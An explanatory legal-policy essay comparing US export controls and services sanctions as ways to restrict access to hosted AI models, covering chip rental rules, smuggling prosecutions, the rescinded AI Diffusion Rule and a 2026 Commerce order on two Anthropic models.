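# Export controls and services sanctions as models for controlling access to hosted AI

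## How export controls and services sanctions work

The United States government restricts what Americans may supply to foreigners mainly through export controls and economic sanctions. Export controls apply to items such as machine tools, computer chips, software and engineering drawings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which of these items need a license before they go abroad. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury Department, enforces sanctions, which forbid Americans to do business with a named person or a whole country. Some sanctions forbid supplying any service to a country, even if no item crosses a border.

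AI developers mostly sell access to their models. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, and customers send it text and receive text back over the internet without ever getting a copy of the model. Export controls are hard to apply to this arrangement because it is not obvious that the provider has exported anything. A ban on services avoids that problem, since answering a paying customer's questions is a service in the ordinary sense, but the provider has to work out who its customers are and where they are. The question is which design suits hosted AI better, and how much prohibited use would get through under either.

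### Controlling an item

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out what exporters may not do, anyone may trade without a license unless the regulations expressly require one. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives exporters an order in which to check for such a requirement.

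According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover every item located in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are produced with American technology. "Enough" means more than 25 percent of the item's value for most destinations and more than 10 percent for the most restricted countries. The rules exclude published software and information, which matters for AI models that developers post online for anyone to download.

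The next step is to classify the product. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code, the Export Control Classification Number, and lists the reasons for controlling it. For instance, 6A007 covers gravity meters, which BIS controls for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters may classify their own products, but a wrong code does not excuse a missing license. Products that fall under the EAR but match no entry on the list are classified as EAR99, a residual class that includes most consumer goods.

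After finding the item's code, the exporter checks the destination on the Country Chart, a grid with countries on one axis and reasons for control on the other. An X in the relevant cell means that the shipment needs a license. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have their own embargo rules.

Even when the cell is empty, the exporter must consider who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Any item, including an EAR99 one, can require a license if it is going to a listed company or will be put to a forbidden use, such as work on missiles. BIS can also create a requirement for a single company by sending it an unpublished notice, which lawyers call an is-informed letter. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the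 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026, it sent one about two models from the AI developer Anthropic.

If any of these checks shows that a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions. If none fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a license and waits for a decision. Exceptions generally help with rules that combine classification and destination, but rarely with a barred end user, a forbidden end use or an embargoed country.

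These controls apply only to exports, a term that is hard to apply to hosted AI. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats such a release as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which is why it is called a "deemed export". A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes, does not count for deemed exports. Anyone who shares a password or other access information, knowing that it will give controlled software or technology to a person who is not allowed to have it, needs the same authorization as for sending the software or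 technology itself.

General Prohibition Seven is an exception because it applies to US persons (roughly, American citizens, residents and companies) rather than to items. Without a license, they may not perform any contract, service or employment that they know will support nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons (with some variation by country), or military intelligence in Russia, China and several other states. This applies even if the work involves nothing subject to the EAR. The export system therefore already contains a narrow ban on services, which depends on the purpose of the service and what the supplier knows.

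### Forbidding a service

Sanctions law starts with the President. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) dates the office to December 1950, when President Truman, after China entered the Korean War, declared a national emergency and froze all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. Most programs now rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 and follow much the same sequence. The President declares an emergency over a foreign threat, then signs an executive order that forbids certain dealings. OFAC writes the regulations, keeps the lists of names and grants permissions. IEEPA covers dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest, which is far wider than exports. An order can forbid a whole category such as "services", and nobody has to classify anything first.

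The order also sets the target, which may be a whole country or region, a government, a sector of an economy, or a set of named people and companies. The programs for Cuba and North Korea include bans on trade in goods and services with the entire country. Many other programs are named after a country but apply only to listed people and companies. The main list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, has thousands of entries. OFAC also treats an unlisted company as blocked if one or more blocked persons own, in total, at least 50 percent of it.

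The duty to comply with sanctions falls on US persons, which means US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone physically in the United States, and companies incorporated there along with their foreign branches. An American engineer at a Paris start-up must therefore obey OFAC's rules, even though the start-up itself may not be bound by most of them. The Cuba, Iran and North Korea programs also cover certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other foreigners still break the law if they cause a US person to violate it, so a foreign reseller who passes an American service on to a barred customer risks liability.

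OFAC grants permission through general and specific licenses. A general license is a published authorization that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. The law firm Willkie gives food, medicine, medical devices and informational materials as typical subjects. A specific license goes to one applicant, case by case. OFAC can list a customer or widen a prohibition, but it has no procedure like the is-informed letter for privately telling one company that its product now needs a license.

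OFAC can require US companies to block a customer's property or ban them from providing services to a place. When a customer is on the Specially Designated Nationals list, a US company must freeze whatever it holds for that customer, put any money into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States, and leave it there. The customer still owns the money but cannot use it. The company must also stop dealing with that customer, wherever in the world they are. For example, an AI provider that finds a listed customer with $500 of prepaid credit must hold the money rather than refund it. A ban on services to a place does not require freezing property. If an unlisted person in North Korea tries to open an account, the company refuses. In both cases, the company must report to OFAC within ten business days, and it must report blocked property again every year.

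### Liability and penalties

OFAC's rules impose strict liability, so it need not show fault or intent to impose a civil penalty, according to Willkie's *Sanctions the US Perspective* (2024). Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a legal reference guide, adds that OFAC can penalize a person who had no reason to know of the violation. What the company knew still affects how OFAC responds and the size of any penalty. In criminal cases, prosecutors typically have to establish a willful or knowing violation.

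The EAR's rules are similar but not identical. BIS (2024) explains in its enforcement guide that it, too, can impose administrative penalties for violations that were not willful. But some of the prohibitions depend on knowledge. The rule on end users and end uses forbids *knowingly* exporting to prohibited end users or for prohibited end uses, and General Prohibition Seven applies to support that a US person knows about or that BIS has warned of. A company that sends a listed item to the wrong country is therefore liable whatever it believed, while one that sells an uncontrolled item may have a defense if it did not know the buyer's purpose. However, "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.

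The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 under ECRA and $377,700 under IEEPA (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*), or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Both amounts date from January 2025. The government normally raises them every year, but Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that they carry over to 2026 because a shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the October 2025 price index used in the formula. BIS can also deny a company the right to export, which would hurt some businesses more than any fine.

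For a hosted model, the fixed sum matters more than the alternative of twice the transaction's value, because a prompt may cost the customer only a few cents. If OFAC counted every prompt as a violation, a thousand prompts from one barred user would carry a theoretical maximum penalty of $377.7 million. OFAC's penalty schedule usually makes the actual penalty far smaller, and the maximum mainly helps lawyers explain to engineers why the sign-up page needs a country check.

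### What the user of a hosted model receives

To use a hosted model, a person opens an account, usually with an email address or phone number and a payment card, and then types a prompt or has a program send one. The prompt goes to a data center, where the model computes an answer that the provider sends back, typically within seconds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of one of the two Anthropic models never see its weights, architecture or source code. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

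Some developers release model weights by publishing them or licensing them to customers. Once a person has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back, see how that person uses them, or disable them if the person is later sanctioned. The EAR's terms easily describe this kind of transfer because an item leaves for a destination and somebody receives it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom the Harvard essay cites, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

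An item-based export control concentrates on the moment before the item leaves, when a license officer can review the buyer. The provider of a hosted model instead decides whether to answer each prompt, usually automatically and for a person it has never met. If it misjudges a customer, it gives away some answers but not the model, and it can refuse the next prompt. However, a patient customer can collect enough answers to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation.

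### One prompt under both systems

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in Almaty, Kazakhstan, asks an AI model to repair the control software of a milling machine. An American company hosts the model in Virginia. The engineer is a Russian citizen, and her employer, a Kazakh trading firm, pays for the account.

For sanctions purposes, the company is a US person supplying a service, so its lawyers need to find out where the service is going and who receives it. They do not have to decide what the model is. Kazakhstan is not under a country-wide ban, but an internet address in Almaty may belong to a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another country and hides where it began. If the engineer is really in Tehran, the company has supplied a service to Iran, and under strict liability its honest belief that she was in Almaty is no defense. Her citizenship matters little, since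 being Russian does not by itself put anyone on a sanctions list. Citizenship can matter for Cubans, because under OFAC's guidance companies must block the property of some Cuban nationals.

Who owns her employer matters a great deal. If one businessman on the sanctions list owns 30 percent of the firm and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake passes the 50 percent threshold. The firm is then off limits even if it isn't on the list itself, and the provider has to freeze the account balance and report it. The provider still has to check whether a general license or one of the statutory exemptions for information covers the exchange.

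Under the EAR, the same prompt first raises the question of what the company exported, since the weights stayed in Virginia and only the answer left. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that BIS has historically not regulated mere remote access to what an item can do, and BIS's old opinions on cloud computing suggest the same. To bring the prompt within the rules, a government lawyer could argue that letting the engineer use the model releases the model's technology to her, or that the answer itself is the item. The Harvard essay credits the second argument to Rozenshtein. It is not far-fetched for a milling machine, because information necessary for developing a controlled machine tool can itself be controlled technology.

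If the controlled item is the model, the provider classifies it once and then checks destinations and users. If the controlled item is the answer, the provider would have to classify every reply by its content before sending it, which exporters of machine tools have never had to do.

If there is an export, its destination is Kazakhstan, and the provider next checks the trading firm and what the milling machine is for. The firm's ownership may also matter. BIS adopted its own 50 percent rule for affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, then suspended it that November for a year. If the engineer were instead in Ohio on a work visa, her citizenship, which hardly mattered to OFAC, would become the deciding fact, because a release to her there would be an export to Russia. If she had a green card, she would no longer be a foreign person and this issue would not arise. Wherever she is,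 General Prohibition Seven forbids the help if the provider knows that the machine serves Russian military intelligence, whether or not there is an export.

An ordinary provider can't easily learn most of this. It has an internet address and a billing country, which are decent evidence of location unless the customer disguises them. OFAC recommends geolocation tools and customer checks for this reason. A provider can search the lists for a company's name, but tracing its shareholders takes work that few providers would do for a customer who spends 20 dollars a month. Prompts are often very good evidence of end use, if the provider reads them. An ordinary sign-up form provides no evidence of nationality. When Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off its two models, the company switched the models off for everybody.

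## Advanced chips: smuggling and rented computing

The chips that train and run AI models should be easy to restrict with an item-based control. A handful of companies design them, one manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and each is a physical object that has to cross a border. BIS has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times. Chips made in Taiwan fall under the EAR because American technology goes into making them.

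BIS sorts these chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the most tightly controlled category.

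A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 may still be able to rent one by the hour from a cloud company. The customer runs its code over the internet, while the chip stays in a data center in, say, Malaysia. For years BIS did not consider this an export, so the rules that blocked sales of the chips did not cover renting them. Hosted AI raises the same difficulty, because the customer uses the model without receiving it.

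### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS set out its position in advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about how the EAR apply to its business. The first, in January 2009, concerned a company that sold computing capacity over a network. BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover the service because the provider neither shipped nor transmitted any item to the customer. Sending the customer a controlled program to install, or a controlled manual, would still be an export. BIS added that the provider was not the exporter of the customer's data. If an engineer used rented machines to design a missile part and then sent the drawings abroad, the engineer would be the exporter.

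In the 2011 opinion, BIS told a cloud provider that it did not need deemed-export licenses for foreign network administrators who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its machines. As before, BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it made no deemed export when an administrator saw some of it.

BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley also describes BIS's treatment of hosted software, the closer precedent for hosted AI. Under that treatment, a company that keeps a program on an American server and lets foreigners use it remotely does not export the program, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

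An ordinary chatbot easily meets the first two of those conditions, because the user downloads no software and sees no code. It is less certain to meet the last, since the model may write out controlled technology in an answer. The opinions date from a time when hosted programs mostly processed what the customer put in, so they are of little help with a program that can supply an engineering method the customer didn't have.

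Leaving rented computing unrestricted made some sense. A buyer keeps a chip for years and can put it to any use, whereas a renter loses access when the contract ends and keeps only the results. BIS has no interest in the results of a weather forecast or a payroll run. But when a customer trains an AI model, the results are the model's weights, so a Chinese lab that rents chips for a few months can keep something as lasting as the chips themselves.

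General Prohibition Seven applied throughout, so an American cloud company could not knowingly rent out machines for work on missiles or for Chinese military intelligence. The prohibition does not cover a commercial lab training a commercial model. Such a lab could still legally use chips abroad and did not need to smuggle them.

### The bill and the first repairs

The most direct remedy is to give BIS power over remote access, as the Remote Access Security Act would. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS could then regulate a foreign person's use of an item over the internet much as it now regulates the item's shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress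 that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

The bill refers to items subject to the EAR, so it reaches beyond chips. If BIS classified an AI model as a controlled item, the same power would seem to extend to using that model through a website, and it would matter much less whether a prompt causes an export. But the bill is not law. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentioned no further action after the House passed it. Senators were pursuing other chip proposals, including congressional review of licenses for sales to China and a system for tracking chips after export.

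Three days after the House vote, BIS published a rule that mostly loosened controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has the same rating as the H100 but more memory. BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips, but it now reviews them case by case. The most powerful chips remain outside the new policy.

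The rule did address remote access, through license conditions. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the exporter must require the final recipient of the chips to screen its own customers, to keep listed parties and companies tied to foreign militaries from using the chips remotely. BIS thus regulated rentals indirectly, through the terms of the sale.

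This approach needs no new law, but it works only when someone applies for a license, and data centers outside the countries subject to licensing did not need one. It also relies on buyers to screen their own customers. If a Chinese cloud company tells Nvidia that it does this, Nvidia has few ways to verify the claim, and BIS has even fewer.

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license for outright chip sales to Chinese companies abroad, such as a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary, based on where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also controlled model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could reasonably ask whether the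 older requirement still applied, and BIS had to settle the question.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that the requirement had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Some still doubted that exporters had understood this. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added to the confusion over which requirements BIS was enforcing, although Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

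Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. It suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months. That looks too long, because BIS announced its non-enforcement policy only about a year before the guidance.

The guidance also let genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads this as covering operators that may have received chips without the license they needed. BIS faces a hard choice because the chips are physical. Once they are running in a foreign data center, BIS can't easily collect them. It can order the operator to switch them off,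 but the data center's other customers would then lose their computing too.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, directly targets the renting of computing power. The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so using a reseller does not avoid the license requirement. BIS decides applications case by case.

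Renting is still not an export under this rule. The license requirement applies to shipping the chip, and renting it out counts as its intended use. Existing missile controls work the same way. A seller may export an ordinary valve without a license until the seller learns that it is for a missile. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position without overturning it. The European Union's sanctions on Russia, by contrast, explicitly ban high-performance computing services.

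In a hypothetical case, a data center operator in Japan orders 4,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan, intending to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined rating of about 15.8 million, above the rule's limit of 12 million. If the server maker knows about the plan or ignores obvious signs of it, it needs a license before it ships.

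The operator might have no Chinese customer when it buys the chips but sign one a year later. In that case the server maker did nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a license. BIS can require one even though the chips have not moved, because the EAR define a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change in who uses an item, or for what, within one foreign country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies whether or not the operator had any part in the original sale.

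The operator might try to stay under the limit by renting out 600 chips in Tokyo, which come to about 9.5 million, and another 300 in Osaka. BIS counts linked data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the two sites were linked in this way, they would total about 14.2 million, and the operator would need a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Building the chips into a Japanese server would not avoid the license requirement either, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

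The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show somebody. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because Chinese shopping and social media companies use a great deal of computing outside China. But it depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips can rank videos and train a language model. A data center operator would have to look at the customer's workload, or take the customer's word, to know whether the exemption applied.

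The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is. Sales to American-owned companies are exempt if the chip supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS says that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. A seller shipping to Malaysia therefore can't avoid the license requirement by not knowing who the eventual customer is, and BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

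Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury oversees OFAC, which could have banned the rental service outright through sanctions, but the rule still controls chips.

### How much computing the limit allows

A limit of 12,000,000 amounts to about 760 H100s. It would cover 2,500 chips only if each had a rating of 4,800, the lowest in the strictest category. It covers fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a rating of about 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the limit. That many chips fill 42 ordinary servers, which fit in one room of a data center.

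The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same rating but slower connections between chips. At that rate, a lab renting 758 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. The limit leaves a Chinese lab enough unlicensed computing to train a model that was close to the frontier two years ago, but training one close to today's frontier would be very slow. Labs also need chips for experiments and for serving users, which count against the same allowance.

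Law firms describe the limit as applying to a data center or a set of linked ones. It does not obviously count the total that one customer rents from several unconnected companies. A lab that rented 700 H100s from each of five providers might keep every provider below the limit, but it would have to split its work into pieces that don't need fast connections between the sites. Training a single large model this way is difficult, but running a finished model for millions of users is much easier, since each chat can go to a different site.

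The new license requirement does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center inside the United States, even though BIS writes that the requirement applies to data centers "wherever located". Someone who buys chips in Texas and installs them in Virginia has not exported them, and the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. The House bill would give BIS a way to reach the Chinese company. So would a services prohibition, because it does not require a border crossing.

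The rule may also affect some providers of hosted AI, apparently as a side effect. An American company that serves its model from a data center in Europe could use more than 760 H100s' worth of computing to answer Chinese-owned customers. It would argue that it sells them answers, not access to computing power. BIS could reply that the rule also covers computing supplied *for* Chinese-owned companies, and that one of its stated aims is to stop them from running advanced models as well as training them. A cautious provider would ask BIS whether the rule applies to it before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

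### Existing customers and past deals

Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS has limited means of punishing a foreign operator with no American assets, but it can refuse to let that operator have more chips. That threat should work best on large companies that plan to expand. It is weaker against a small company set up to serve one Chinese customer, which may never need a second shipment.

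The rule's implications for earlier deals are more contentious. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exports *for* companies with Chinese parents already needed a license. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese lab had promised to rent all of them, one could argue, on a broad reading of "for," that the chips were for the lab and that somebody should have applied for a license at the time.

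Wiley takes the opposite view of the earlier law, saying that before the rule, export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be shipped without a license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. The companies that signed those contracts have the stronger argument. BIS had told the industry for more than a decade that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and it needed a new section of the EAR, with its own numerical limit and grace period, to cover such sales.

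BIS can fine a company twice the value of the transaction, so the fine for a shipment of 5,000 H100s, which costs something like $150 million, could be about $300 million. This gives chip exporters a strong reason to ask who will use the chips. The disagreement about past deals may still make companies less willing to report themselves, since they would be conceding the point they dispute.

### How much gets through

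Chinese companies get access to advanced chips by smuggling them or by renting computing abroad, and the evidence does not always distinguish between the two. Smuggling is leakage in the strict sense because the rules forbid it. Renting abroad was mostly lawful until November 2026, so it shows how much the old rules did not cover.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Any such figure depends on press reports, resellers' claims and assumptions about how many deals remain hidden. The median is only a rough guide, but if all of the chips were H100s, it would be enough for about 185 data centers at the November limit.

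Criminal cases give firmer numbers for particular schemes. In the smallest of the well-known cases, a Florida indictment from November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China and trying to send 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The following month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case it called Operation Gatekeeper. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips.

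The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At typical server prices, that would be roughly 10,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. That makes the low end of the think tank's range hard to believe, but it is not much help in judging the high end.

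The investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, shows how one business can be suspected of smuggling chips while also renting out computing power. ABC News reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal regardless of the rules on rental. Singapore's government has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. A seller looking at Megaspeed's orders would have found it hard to tell the two activities apart, because chips for lawful rental and chips for smuggling go to the same address.

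The Megaspeed case suggests that an item-based control can be slow to respond. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China.

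Inspectors can visit a data center and count the servers, but nobody can inspect a million prompts this way. Inspection only helps if it happens before the chips are moved elsewhere, because they cannot be recovered afterwards.

There is no comparable count of rented chips, partly because customers did not need a license to rent them. Existing data centers must now file applications to keep their large Chinese customers, and these applications may give BIS its first rough count.

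Even if BIS refused every license, a Chinese lab that rents computing abroad could keep renting below the limit or look for chips in the United States, where the new rule does not appear to apply. It could also reduce the computing it needs by distilling American hosted models, which no chip control can prevent.

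## AI models treated as export-controlled items

Chip controls restrict the machines that train and run AI models, but not the finished models. Since January 2025, governments have also tried to control models directly. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, to the Commerce Control List. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models. In October 2026, China proposed adding its leading models to its catalogue of restricted technologies.

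### A list entry for model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, a classification for the closed weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand H100s running at their full rated speed would need almost four months to perform that many operations, and real training runs are much slower.

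BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or rivals can work them out, but the weights come only from an expensive training run. BIS worried that covered models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and could support serious cyberattacks. The rule therefore required a license to send covered weights to any country, including allies, because BIS saw some risk of theft even at a trusted company in a friendly state. In reviewing applications, officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted.

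The entry did not cover open models. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights after publication. BIS also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open ones, since controlling them would achieve little. In principle, a foreign lab could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing the weights of a strong enough model.

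A developer can easily check a count of training operations against its own records, but the count is a poor indicator of what the model can do. DeepSeek's V3 performed close to the level of frontier models, though its training run was well under the threshold.

For hosted AI, entry 4E091 mostly limited where a provider could put its servers. A customer in Beijing who sent a prompt to a model in Virginia received no weights, so the provider needed no license under the entry. If the provider copied the model to a data center in India to answer customers there faster, it exported the weights. BIS accepted that American developers might need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well, but wanted strict security around those copies.

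BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also affected companies that rent out computing power for training. It added a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that a seller must look into. The red flag applied when a cloud company helped train a covered model for a customer with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in certain countries. That customer would own the weights and would presumably want to move them to its home country.

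No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, however. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Commerce explained that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS finished a formal rulemaking. The law firm Pillsbury adds that GAO considered the instruction not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted that instruction. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan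 Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later.

BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted chip rentals. For the 18 months before that, the United States had a classification for advanced AI models, 4E091, that it did not use. No entry on the control list now specifically covers model weights, so a developer can probably send closed weights to most countries without a license. Embargoes and restrictions on listed companies and certain end uses still apply.

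### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The requirement included transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the document as an is-informed letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick.

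Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It told customers that it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. Anthropic could have cut off foreign addresses fairly quickly, but that would not have satisfied Commerce, because a German student in Boston was as much a foreign person as one in Berlin. To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed to verify every user's nationality with something like a passport check.

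Commerce cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The military-intelligence provision fits the order poorly because it lists particular countries, while the order applied even to Canadians and Danes. The essay in Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce's best defense is probably that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto, so Commerce cannot treat any foreign user as safe. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any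 product sold online.

Mayer Brown thinks BIS had more factual support, because the models' reported hacking abilities gave it a public basis for finding a risk. The firm still calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security also contrasts the requirement with earlier letters, which usually restricted sales to specific customers.

ECRA's provision on emerging technologies is not tied to a list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. But the statute calls for several departments to identify such technologies together, and Kessler later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he said is-informed letters do not require one. Even if that is true of is-informed letters in general, this part of ECRA may still require a review.

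Commerce also had to treat a model as an item. Mayer Brown points out that the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights but left open whether a model as a whole is "technology". The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not name the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when it was not meant to cover chatbots.

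### Whether an answer releases the model

For a foreign user inside the United States, the order depends on treating access as a deemed export. Commerce has to show that letting the user prompt the model "releases" technology or source code to them, even though they see only the model's answers.

BIS's past statements make this hard for the department. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not one either. An engineer whose badge opens a room of controlled drawings has only potential access until she reads them. Similarly, a person with a Fable account could perhaps get something dangerous out of the model, but most people never try.

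Commerce has a slightly stronger case when the user is abroad, because the model's answer leaves the country. However, BIS had long told companies that remote use of software was not an export, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control such use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency claims.

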